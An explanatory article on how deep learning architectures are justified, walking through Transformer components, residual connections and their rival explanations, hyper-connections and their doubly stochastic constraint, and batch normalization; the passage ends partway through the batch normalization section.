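# Theory and trial and error in the design of deep learning architectures

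## What counts as theory, intuition and post hoc explanation in network design

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small calculations. Deep learning means fitting such functions to data when the calculations run through many successive layers. It is used to build image classifiers, translation systems and the language models behind chatbots. A network's architecture is the fixed structure that determines which operations it applies, in what order and at what size. People choose the architecture before the network processes any data.

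Researchers disagree about how much reasoning goes into the choice of a network's design. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is emerging, but they concede that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error. Critics have called the field alchemy, notably in a 2017 dispute. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what a network is and of the different things people mean when they say there is a reason for a design.

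### Networks, training and architecture

The simplest networks arrange numbers in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last holds the output. To compute a number in any later layer, the computer multiplies each number in the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the whole step as

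$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

where the $a_j$ are the numbers in the previous layer, the $w_{ij}$ the weights and $b_i$ the bias. The activation function matters more than its simplicity suggests. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) shows a small example network with layers of 3, 4, 6 and 1 numbers. The first two layers are connected by 3 × 4 = 12 weights, and the second layer has 4 biases, which makes 16 adjustable numbers. The third and fourth layers add 30 and 7 more, for a total of 53. The architecture is the list (3, 4, 6, 1) together with the activation function. Training sets the 53 adjustable numbers, which are called parameters.

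Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. One common loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, summed over the examples. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

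$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer chooses and the network does not learn.

The gradient indicates how to change each of the 53 parameters but not the layer sizes (3, 4, 6, 1), so ordinary training leaves the architecture as the designer set it. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) compares the architecture to a measuring instrument that a scientist leaves unquestioned during an experiment. It also notes that background theory justifies the instrument, whereas practical knowledge justifies the architecture. Researchers often reuse a structure that worked before or slightly alter an old one. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) lists trial and error among the main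 drivers of network design and recalls that, until a few years earlier, it was popular to call designing neural networks "a dark art."

### Why universal approximation does not choose a network

The most famous theorem about neural networks narrows the choice of architecture less than it first appears to. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the version that George Cybenko proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region.

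Cybenko used the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that rises from 0 to 1. A very large weight makes the rise so steep that the sigmoid is almost a step. Subtracting one step from another that starts a little earlier leaves a bump. Bumps of suitable heights, set side by side, can approximate any continuous curve, and narrower bumps fit it more closely.

Halverson points out that the theorem doesn't specify how many neurons (units of the hidden layer) a given accuracy requires, or guarantee that gradient descent will ever reach the good parameters. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) warns that the number of neurons may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the bumps show roughly why. Ten intervals cover one input tolerably well, but a grid with ten intervals per input has a hundred cells for two inputs and $10^{100}$ for a hundred. *A Primer on Neural Network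 Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) argues against the inference that nobody needs more than one hidden layer, partly because training may settle on a function that fits the examples but is not the one that generated them.

Even a theorem without these gaps would not help a designer choose between architectures, because nearly every candidate satisfies it. For the broad class of feedforward networks (those in which data flow only from input to output) that *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) covers, universal approximation is equivalent to having an activation function that is not a straight line. Halverson cites a corresponding theorem for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that when two universal architectures differ consistently in practice, the reason must be something other than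 one of them being unable to represent the answer. However, Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, credits results of this kind with making it plausible that networks can learn very complex tasks at all.

### One Transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base model. The attention calculation does not use word order, so the model first adds a positional encoding to each vector, a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position.

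A block has two main parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply matching entries, then add) gives a score for that pair. A function named softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights:

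$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a query. In Halverson's example, the vector for "bank" takes up information from "river," and so comes to represent the right kind of bank. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices and with queries of length 64. These units are attention heads. In models that generate text, a mask removes the scores for later tokens, so that each prediction depends only on what came before.

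The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, applies ReLU and compresses them back to 512. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens To Agents* that these layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. The original dimensions match that proportion, since attention uses four 512-by-512 matrices and the feed-forward layer uses two matrices, each four times as large as one attention matrix.

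Both parts also use a residual connection and normalization. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction to its input. Normalization rescales the numbers to a standard range. Layer normalization, the kind used in Transformers, does this for each token's vector by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If $F$ is either main part and $x$ is its input, the 2017 design computes $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + F(x))$. The GPT-like models in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) normalize earlier, computing $x + F(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))$. The running sum that passes from block to block is called the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six blocks to process the source sentence and six slightly larger ones to produce the translation. Barolo reports that current language models have from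 12 to more than 100 blocks.

### Four kinds of support

None of this explains why the parts are there. The 2017 paper contains small examples of four quite different kinds of reasons.

The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ comes from a derivation, an argument made before training that leads from stated assumptions to a particular design or numerical setting. Suppose that the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product is then a sum of $d_k$ terms, and its variance is $d_k$. With queries of length 64, the standard deviation of the scores is 8, and if one score is 8 higher than another, softmax gives it about 3,000 times the weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the standard deviation to 1 and that ratio to about 2.7. The calculation is exact, although its assumptions describe a network at the start of training better than one at the end.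 The reason for scaling the scores was less certain. Earlier experiments had shown that unscaled dot products did worse than another scoring method when $d_k$ was large, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" this happens because large scores push softmax into a region where the gradients almost vanish.

"Attention Is All You Need" offers mainly an informal argument for attention. In a recurrent network, the older design that processes tokens one after another, a signal from the first word to the last must pass through every word between them. Attention connects any two words in one step. The argument is that shorter paths make distant relationships easier to learn. The path lengths can be counted, but the claim that shorter paths make learning easier rests on experience with earlier networks. Analogies, such as a comparison with the brain, are also informal arguments, which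 can suggest a good design without determining its details.

Vaswani and colleagues also had an informal argument for their positional encodings. They built them from sine and cosine waves because they hypothesized that these would help the model use relative positions. They also trained a version that learned its own encodings, and the results were nearly identical. They kept the waves because they hoped these would work better on sequences longer than any in training. The experiment showed that either option worked on that translation task, but it did not support the original hypothesis.

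A post hoc explanation is an account that researchers produce after they have found that a component works. Descriptions of what individual attention heads do are of this kind, because researchers do not assign functions to the heads in advance. Vaswani and colleagues inspected the attention weights of trained models and reported that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. This observation may be correct, but it played no part in the choice of eight heads, and inspecting the weights does not establish that the model's translations depend on the observed pattern.

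### Predicting a result and fitting one

Post hoc explanations are often distrusted, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, show why with a parody about two well-known puzzles. In double descent, error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. In grokking, a network performs well on its training examples early in training but on new examples only much later. They rounded the parameters of such networks, counted the prime numbers among them and found that the count tracked performance on new data in both cases. They add that one could even invent a mechanism in which hidden arithmetic symmetries favor prime weights. The correlation is real, but it gives no reason to expect that encouraging prime weights would help a designer.

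Philosophers discuss this as prediction versus accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Both now assert the same sequence, ending in heads, on the same evidence, yet most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results is not.

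John Maynard Keynes objected that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its value. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds are what support it. Colin Howson added a case in which fitting a hypothesis to the data is legitimate. Someone draws tickets many times from an urn, putting each one back, and estimates the share of black tickets in the urn from the share drawn. The data support this estimate well, even though it was fitted to them, because there was already good reason to trust the model of the draws. A fact known for decades can also test a theory that nobody built to fit it, as the orbit of Mercury tested Einstein's general relativity.

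These objections defeat a rule based on timing alone, but not Karl Popper's requirement that a theory risk being wrong. A post hoc explanation of a network component can meet that requirement by yielding a prospective prediction, which states what an experiment will show before anyone runs it. An old result can also provide such a test if it played no part in shaping the explanation.

In machine learning, readers often cannot tell which kind of evidence they have. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a recurrent habit of presenting hypotheses formed after the results as if they had come first. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most experimental work in the field is exploratory but presented as confirmatory, and that papers introducing a new method usually compare it with its rivals under conditions that favor the new method. Nguyen observes, more mildly,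 that researchers typically start from a baseline that works and explore from there, so their successes are seldom confirmed predictions. This is a reasonable way to find good designs, but it means that the explanation published with a successful design has often not been tested separately.

### Removing a part and changing a cause

The experiment most often used to support a component is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the network to see how performance changes. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) trace the term's use for technical systems to Allen Newell. They observe that authors commonly use ablations to justify a design choice after the fact, with little interest in how the network works inside.

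Experiments by Hütten and colleagues show that the effect of removing part of a network depends heavily on whether it is removed before or after training. They studied DETR, a Transformer that locates objects in photographs, using an encoder to process the image and a decoder to produce boxes around the objects. When DETR's designers trained a version with no encoder blocks, accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points, and shortening the decoder lowered it more. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected that damage to the decoder's attention would reduce a trained network's accuracy the most. They took a trained DETR and set up to half of the attention weights in one component to zero at random, repeating this 100 times at each level of damage. Damage to the encoder's attention had the largest effect, lowering a measure of box accuracy by 39 points, while damage to the attention among the decoder's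 own vectors made almost no difference.

The two sets of experiments used different measures, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. The reversal still makes sense, because a network can learn to work without an encoder if it never had one, but comes to depend on an encoder it was trained with. Saying that a component matters can therefore mean either that a network trained without it would not have developed a substitute or that the finished network relies on it.

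Neither result explains why the component matters. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes a similar distinction, noting that ablation measures the causal importance of a component but not the causal relationships between components. Finding the reason requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the suspected cause. For example, deleting the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ and finding that training gets worse would be an ablation, and would confirm only that the divisor helps. The proposed reason is that large scores make the gradients vanish. To test that, one could keep the divisor and enlarge the scores by some other means, or delete it and shrink the initial weights so that the scores still start out small. If the reason is right, training should suffer in the first case and largely recover in the second. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that in experiments on trained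 networks, the change in behavior should fit the hypothesis and should not be one that any disturbance would produce.

### Three questions for any design

For any component or architecture, one can ask what reason its designers gave before they trained it, what they tried and which alternatives they compared it with, and whether the later explanation has passed a test that could have refuted it.

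For the divisor, the 2017 paper answers the first question with a variance calculation under idealized assumptions, cites an earlier comparison between scoring methods for the second, and offers only a suspicion for the third. What designers tried is usually the hardest of the three to establish because journals and conferences across the field favor positive results, as Herrmann and colleagues note, and a variant that failed may go unreported.

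## Residual connections: a simple argument followed by competing explanations

Residual connections were developed to address a problem with training very deep networks. The leading image classifiers of 2015 had between sixteen and thirty layers, and designers expected more layers to help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that adding layers beyond some depth made performance worse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a network of 56 layers made more errors than one of 20. The deeper network also did worse on its training examples, which ruled out memorization of those examples, often the reason a large network does badly on new pictures.

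In theory, the deeper network should not have a higher training error. Adding 36 layers that each pass on their input unchanged to a trained 20-layer network produces a 56-layer network with exactly the same training error. Good weights for the deeper network therefore exist, but training failed to find them. Universal approximation theorems similarly show what a network can represent, but not whether gradient descent will find it.

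### The argument and the first results

He and colleagues proposed to make copying easy. If a group of layers ought to compute some function $H(x)$, let the group learn only the difference $F(x) = H(x) - x$, and add the input back afterwards:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

To copy its input, an ordinary group of layers has to reproduce it through several nonlinear steps, while a residual group can shrink its weights to zero.

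They hypothesized that the residual form is easier to train. They conceded that the best function for a real layer is unlikely to be pure copying, but wrote that the reformulation "may help to precondition the problem." If the best function is closer to copying the input than to outputting zero, a small correction should be easier to find than the whole function.

The experimental results were much clearer. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain network's error rose from 27.94% at 18 layers to 28.54% at 34. With residual connections, it fell from 27.88% to 25.03%. The connections in this comparison add no parameters, so the extra accuracy can't come from a larger model. At 18 layers, where plain training still worked, they made almost no difference to the final error but sped up early training. On CIFAR-10, a plain network of 110 layers stayed above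 60% error, while the residual version averaged 6.61%. A combination of residual networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest.

It remained unclear why the plain networks failed. The usual explanation was the vanishing gradient, in which the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers until the early ones receive almost nothing. Kaiming He and his colleagues thought this unlikely, because their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's numbers using averages over a batch of examples, and they had checked that the gradients were a reasonable size. Training three times as long did not help. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly and left the reason to future work.

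Bypasses as such were not new. Highway Networks, which Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published earlier the same year, put a gate on each one. A gate is a learned multiplier that depends on the input, here written $t(x)$ and lying between 0 and 1:

$$y = t(x)\,F(x) + (1 - t(x))\,x$$

When $t$ is near 0, the layer copies its input, and when $t$ is near 1, the bypass closes. The residual design drops the gate, so its bypass never closes. From what was known in 2015, it was hard to say which design was better, since a gated network can learn to behave much like an ungated one and can also do other things.

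### A direct path for the signal

The designers offered their own explanation a few months later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied the formula repeatedly. If nothing but addition happens on the bypass, then the input to a late block $L$ is the input to any earlier block $l$ plus a sum of corrections:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$$

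Differentiating the loss $E$ gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

The 1 in the bracket is important because it lets some of the gradient reach the early block without passing through any weights.

This account makes a prediction that experiments could refute. If every bypass multiplies its signal by a constant $\lambda$, the 1 becomes $\lambda$ multiplied by itself once per block. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $0.5^{54}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, so almost none of the direct signal remains. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this and several other obstructions on CIFAR-10, taking the median of five runs for each design.

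| On the bypass | On the correction $F$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 6.61% |
| Multiply by 0.5 | Nothing | Failed (above 20%) |
| Multiply by 0.5 | Multiply by 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Highway-style gate, best starting value | Complementary gate | 8.70% |
| Gate, half open at the start | Nothing | 12.86% |
| Gate, almost fully open at the start | Nothing | 6.91% |
| Learned 1×1 convolution | Nothing | 12.22% |

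The last three designs could have learned to pass the signal through unchanged, so they can represent everything the original can, and their higher error must come from training. The 1×1 convolution, which applies a small learned matrix at each position in the image, had slightly improved on the plain bypass in a 34-layer ImageNet network in 2015. At 110 layers it nearly doubled the error on CIFAR-10, and it similarly harmed a 101-layer ImageNet network. A long product of factors would explain why the harm appeared only in the deeper networks.

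The derivation also revealed a flaw in the 2015 design, which applied ReLU after each addition and so altered the signal on the skip path. Moving normalization and ReLU to the start of $F$ fixed this. Error fell from 6.61% to 6.37% at 110 layers and from 5.93% to 5.46% at 164, and a network of 1,001 layers reached 4.62%. GPT-like models also normalize at the start of $F$.

Putting ReLU at the end of $F$ also leaves the bypass clear, yet error rose to 7.84%, so a clear path is not sufficient. He and colleagues plausibly explained the increase by noting that such an $F$ can never be negative, so the running sum can only grow.

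### Many short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded the same formula differently. With two blocks,

$$y = x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

and a signal has four routes: through neither block, through the first, through the second, or through both. Each further block doubles the number, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ routes. They compared this collection to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged.

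They then found that deleting any one layer from a trained 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block from a trained 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. The error rose gradually as they removed or swapped more blocks. Removing 10 of 54 blocks leaves only about one route in a thousand, yet the error was still only around 20%.

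Most of the routes pass through roughly half the blocks. Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient survives along routes of each length and found that it falls exponentially as routes get longer. They then multiplied this amount by the number of routes of that length and found that most of the gradient comes from routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. They argue that residual connections make very deep networks trainable by providing short routes, rather than by carrying the gradient through the network's full depth.

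The deletion experiments are weaker evidence for the ensemble explanation than they look, because they show what a trained network relies on, not why it trained well. A network that didn't resemble an ensemble should also tolerate these deletions, since Kaiming He and colleagues had already observed in 2015 that each layer of a deep residual network changes the signal only a little.

Building a shallow network with many parallel branches is a better test, because it removes the depth and keeps the supposed ensemble. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) did this with ten parallel corrections in each block. A 14-layer version with as many parameters as the 110-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, which is about as good as the deep network. An 8-layer version with 23 corrections per block had an error of 7.37%, so some depth still mattered. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016)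 suggests that the two views need not conflict, because the effective ensemble changes during training, mainly through a scaling factor in batch normalization, so a network can be easy to train and still benefit from its depth.

### Gradients that resemble noise

Neither account properly addresses the observation that gradients in the plain networks had not vanished. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) starts from this observation. If the gradients are large enough and training still fails, the problem may be their pattern.

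"The Shattered Gradients Problem" studies a network simple enough to plot, with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each layer. The paper examines the gradient of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs before any training. With one hidden layer, the gradient changes gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it jumps erratically. A 50-layer residual network falls in between. The jumps matter because a training step averages over many examples. When the gradients at similar inputs are unrelated, a change that helps with one picture may help or hurt with a nearly identical one.

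Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how fast the similarity disappears. In a plain network with suitably scaled starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ for a neuron $L$ layers from the output, or about $10^{-15}$ at fifty layers. Residual connections alone raise this only to $(3/4)^L$, which is still less than one in a million at fifty layers, and the variance of the gradient doubles with every layer. With batch normalization added, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is about 0.14 at fifty layers. On this theory, the benefit comes from combining residual connections with batch normalization.

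The calculation describes fully connected networks at the start of training and assumes that, for any two inputs, a quarter of the neurons in each layer respond to both. They say the effect on the rest of training is an open problem. They then removed the suspected cause with a "looks linear" initialization, which chooses starting weights that make the whole network a linear function at first. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so it cannot shatter. In preliminary experiments, this let them train networks of about 200 layers with no residual connections.

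### How far the explanations compete

A fourth account, best known from a 2018 paper by Hao Li and colleagues, is that residual connections smooth the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's parameters. Gradient descent can follow the slope of a smoother surface more reliably.

All four explanations could be true together. The first two use the same algebra, because the 1 in the 2016 derivation is the route that skips every block. Shattering concerns how the gradient varies between inputs, and smoothness concerns how the loss varies with the parameters. The disagreement is over which of these properties a deep network needs.

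One existing experiment halved the signal on each bypass. This leaves all $2^{54}$ routes in place but multiplies the signal on a route that skips $k$ blocks by $0.5^k$, which weakens the shortest routes most. The network failed to train. The number of routes alone therefore can't explain the benefit, although the failure is consistent with both the direct-path account and the importance of short routes. The table also counts against a remark by Veit and colleagues that a residual network is equivalent to a Highway Network with every gate at one half. Taken literally, that describes the network in the third row, which has almost twice the error.

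The looks-linear result is evidence against the short-routes explanation, because a plain network has no short routes through its layers. If plain networks initialized this way matched residual networks of equal depth in accuracy, short and direct routes would be a convenient way to keep gradients orderly, but not a necessary one. The actual result is weaker, since it shows only that a plain network of 200 layers can be trained. The converse experiment would keep the residual connections, scramble the similarity between gradients in some other way, and check whether training breaks down. Smoothness is the hardest of the four explanations to test by itself, since almost anything that makes training easier could also make the loss surface look smoother.

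### Widening the residual path

Designers did not need to settle this in order to use one of the explanations. Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream of a Transformer with several parallel streams, usually four. If $X_l$ holds the streams as rows, each layer computes

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}} X_l + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^{T} F(H^{\mathrm{pre}} X_l)$$

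The weights in $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ blend the four streams into one input for the layer. The weights in $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ set how much of the layer's output goes into each stream. $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the streams. The network learns all three, and they vary from token to token. Because $F$ still receives a single vector of the usual size, the extra streams add very little arithmetic.

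They replace the 1 on the 2015 design's bypass with a product of mixing matrices, one for each layer, so the argument about $\lambda$ applies again. If each layer amplifies the signal by a factor of 1.1, sixty layers amplify it by $1.1^{60}$, or about 300. A factor of 0.9 leaves less than 0.2% of it. Either factor would seem harmless in a single layer, but nothing built into the network keeps the product near 1.

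Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured the combined effect in a model with 27 billion parameters (*mHC*, 2025). They took the largest row or column sum of the product of the matrices, which gives the worst-case amplification of the forward signal or the gradient. It peaked near 3,000, which a factor of about 1.14 per layer would produce over sixty layers. At around step 12,000 of training, the loss jumped and the gradients became erratic.

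Fixing every mixing matrix to the identity, so that each stream simply carries on, would have restored the old guarantee but ended the exchange between streams. Xie and colleagues looked for something in between and required each matrix to be doubly stochastic: no negative entries, and every row and column summing to 1. With two streams, an example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

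If the streams hold 10 and 0, applying the matrix once gives 9 and 1, and applying it again gives 8.2 and 1.8. The total stays at 10, and no value can exceed the largest starting value. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this guarantee holds at any depth. With a single stream, the only such matrix is the number 1, and the design reduces to the ordinary residual connection. mHC stands for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, where the manifold is the geometric set these matrices belong to.

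To enforce the rule, the model makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, a procedure known as Sinkhorn-Knopp. It stops after 20 rounds, so the sums are only approximately 1. The worst-case amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6, and training was stable. This is one of the clearest cases in the field of an explanation guiding a design. A 2016 analysis of image classifiers identified a product that had to stay near 1, the product moved far from 1 in a new architecture, and a constraint derived from the analysis fixed the problem.

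The effect on accuracy was smaller. The constrained model took 6.7% longer to train than an ordinary residual model and beat it on all eight benchmarks, for instance by 51.0 to 43.8 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 53.8 to 46.7 on grade-school mathematics. Despite its unstable training, the unconstrained version also beat the ordinary model on all eight, scoring 48.9 and 53.2 on those two, so most of the improvement at this size came from the streams. The constraint matters more as protection against failed training runs in larger models, where a failure is very expensive.

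DeepSeek (2026) used mHC with four streams in both of its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Training was still unstable at times, but DeepSeek traced the instability to a different part of the network. The Korean developer Motif Technologies ran into a problem in mHC itself when training *Motif 3* (2026), a model with 314 billion parameters. mHC's guarantee held for the mixing matrices, but it did not cover what the layers write into the streams. The original design lets the weights in $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ go as high as 2, and Motif Technologies found that these weights repeatedly amplified the layers' outputs until extreme values built up. It lowered the limit from 2 to 1 during training.

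### What the streams do after training

Besides stability, the case for mHC rested on the claim that streams benefit from exchanging information, which is why Xie and colleagues did not simply use the identity. Their evidence was an ablation of the unconstrained design. Learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, learned reading lowered it by a further 0.003 and learned writing by another 0.002, so mixing appeared to account for most of the gain. However, they added the parts in that order and reported no version with learned reading and writing but without mixing, so any gain that reading or writing could also have produced was credited to mixing.

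Several groups have since examined trained models. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained small language models with four streams and found that the layers came to read mostly from one stream and write mostly to it. After the first layers, the mixing matrices were close to the identity. They then trained versions in which five out of six mixing matrices were the identity from the start. On text like the training data, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. On another collection of text, the larger model did clearly worse, with perplexity rising from 50.95 to 55.15.

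Alimaskina and colleagues attributed the imbalance to all four streams starting as identical copies, which lets a small early advantage for one stream reinforce itself. When they gave each copy slightly different learned scales, the imbalance shrank and perplexity improved in nearly every comparison, in one case from 24.61 to 22.78. Mixing then seemed to matter in that model, since replacing most of it with the identity raised perplexity to 24.35. In a smaller model, the same replacement still helped. These results support their explanation of the imbalance more strongly than they support a general need for mixing.

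Stream use was less lopsided in a large model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. A typical layer effectively used about two of the four streams, but which ones changed with depth, and the streams held distinct information. Mixing was again concentrated in the early layers. Replacing the mixing matrices in the last 21 layers with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9% and left the average score on six benchmarks unchanged, while replacing those in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%.

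In this model, though, recomputing those early matrices for every token made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each matrix with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by just 0.2%. They add that one can't tell from the finished model why the later matrices stayed near the identity. Exchange may have been useless there, or the rescaling procedure may have passed on too little of the gradient for the network to learn it.

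The 41% is also easy to misread because, as with DETR's encoder, a model trained without the part might have learned to manage without it. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) tested this on document search models in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*. They added four streams to an existing model and trained it further, once with learned mixing and once with the identity throughout. The average retrieval scores were 0.4410 and 0.4415, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Giving different streams different objectives, one for matching exact words and one for matching meaning, did help, and this gain also remained without mixing. These models are much smaller, their task is narrow, and they started from a network already trained with a single stream, so the result may not carry over to a large language model trained from scratch.

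Similarity between streams is a poor guide to their function. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) set pairs of streams to zero in a model with 781 million parameters, then restored one of the two and measured how far the model's predictions recovered. Streams 0 and 2 were similar, and restoring either one undid most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 also had fairly similar contents, but restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%.

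Other developers have started to simplify the design. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview keeps four streams but fixes the mixing matrix to the identity, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses four branches with gates that depend on the input. Training the full and simplified designs on the same data at that scale would show how much of the gain came from mixing.

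## Batch normalization: a widely used method whose first explanation failed

The plain and residual networks that Kaiming He and his colleagues trained in 2015 all used batch normalization, a method that was only months old. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, explained why the method should work, measured a large speed-up in training, and ran a small experiment to support their explanation. Textbooks still teach that explanation, but it has not held up, although the speed-up has.

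### The calculation

Training processes a small batch of examples at a time. Take a single neuron and write down the weighted sum it computes for each example, before the activation function. Suppose that a batch of four examples gives 3, 9, 11 and 17. Batch normalization then takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean, which is 10.
2. Compute the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5.
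3. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.
4. Multiply by a learned scale $\gamma$ and add a learned shift $\beta$. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the results are −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

In one formula,

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the batch mean and variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last step allows the network to undo the others: $\gamma = 5$ and $\beta = 10$ would restore the original numbers. Unlike layer normalization, batch normalization averages over different examples, so the output for one picture depends on the other pictures in its batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data instead.

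Gradient descent has to take the normalization into account. Otherwise, a step may raise a neuron's bias to lower the loss, subtracting the mean cancels the change, and the next step raises the bias again. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up this way in early experiments.

### The reason and the speed-up

Every training step changes the earlier layers, so the distribution of a later layer's inputs keeps changing and that layer has to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, after "covariate shift", the statistical term for new data whose inputs are distributed differently from those in the training data. They argued that holding the mean and variance of a layer's inputs steady would reduce the shift and speed up training.

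Their main test used a version of Inception, an image classifier with 13.6 million parameters. Without batch normalization, it took 31.0 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding only batch normalization cut this to 13.3 million. The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from a version that needed 2.1 million, but that version also had a learning rate five times higher and six other changes. One of the six, more thorough shuffling of the examples, raised accuracy by about a percentage point by itself. The original network could not use the higher learning rate because its parameters grew until they overflowed.

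A short derivation in the same paper helps explain why larger steps became safe, and it doesn't involve covariate shift. Doubling all the neuron's weights turns 3, 9, 11 and 17 into 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean and standard deviation also double, so the normalized values stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the weights halves. A step that is too large lengthens the weight vector, which makes the following steps smaller.

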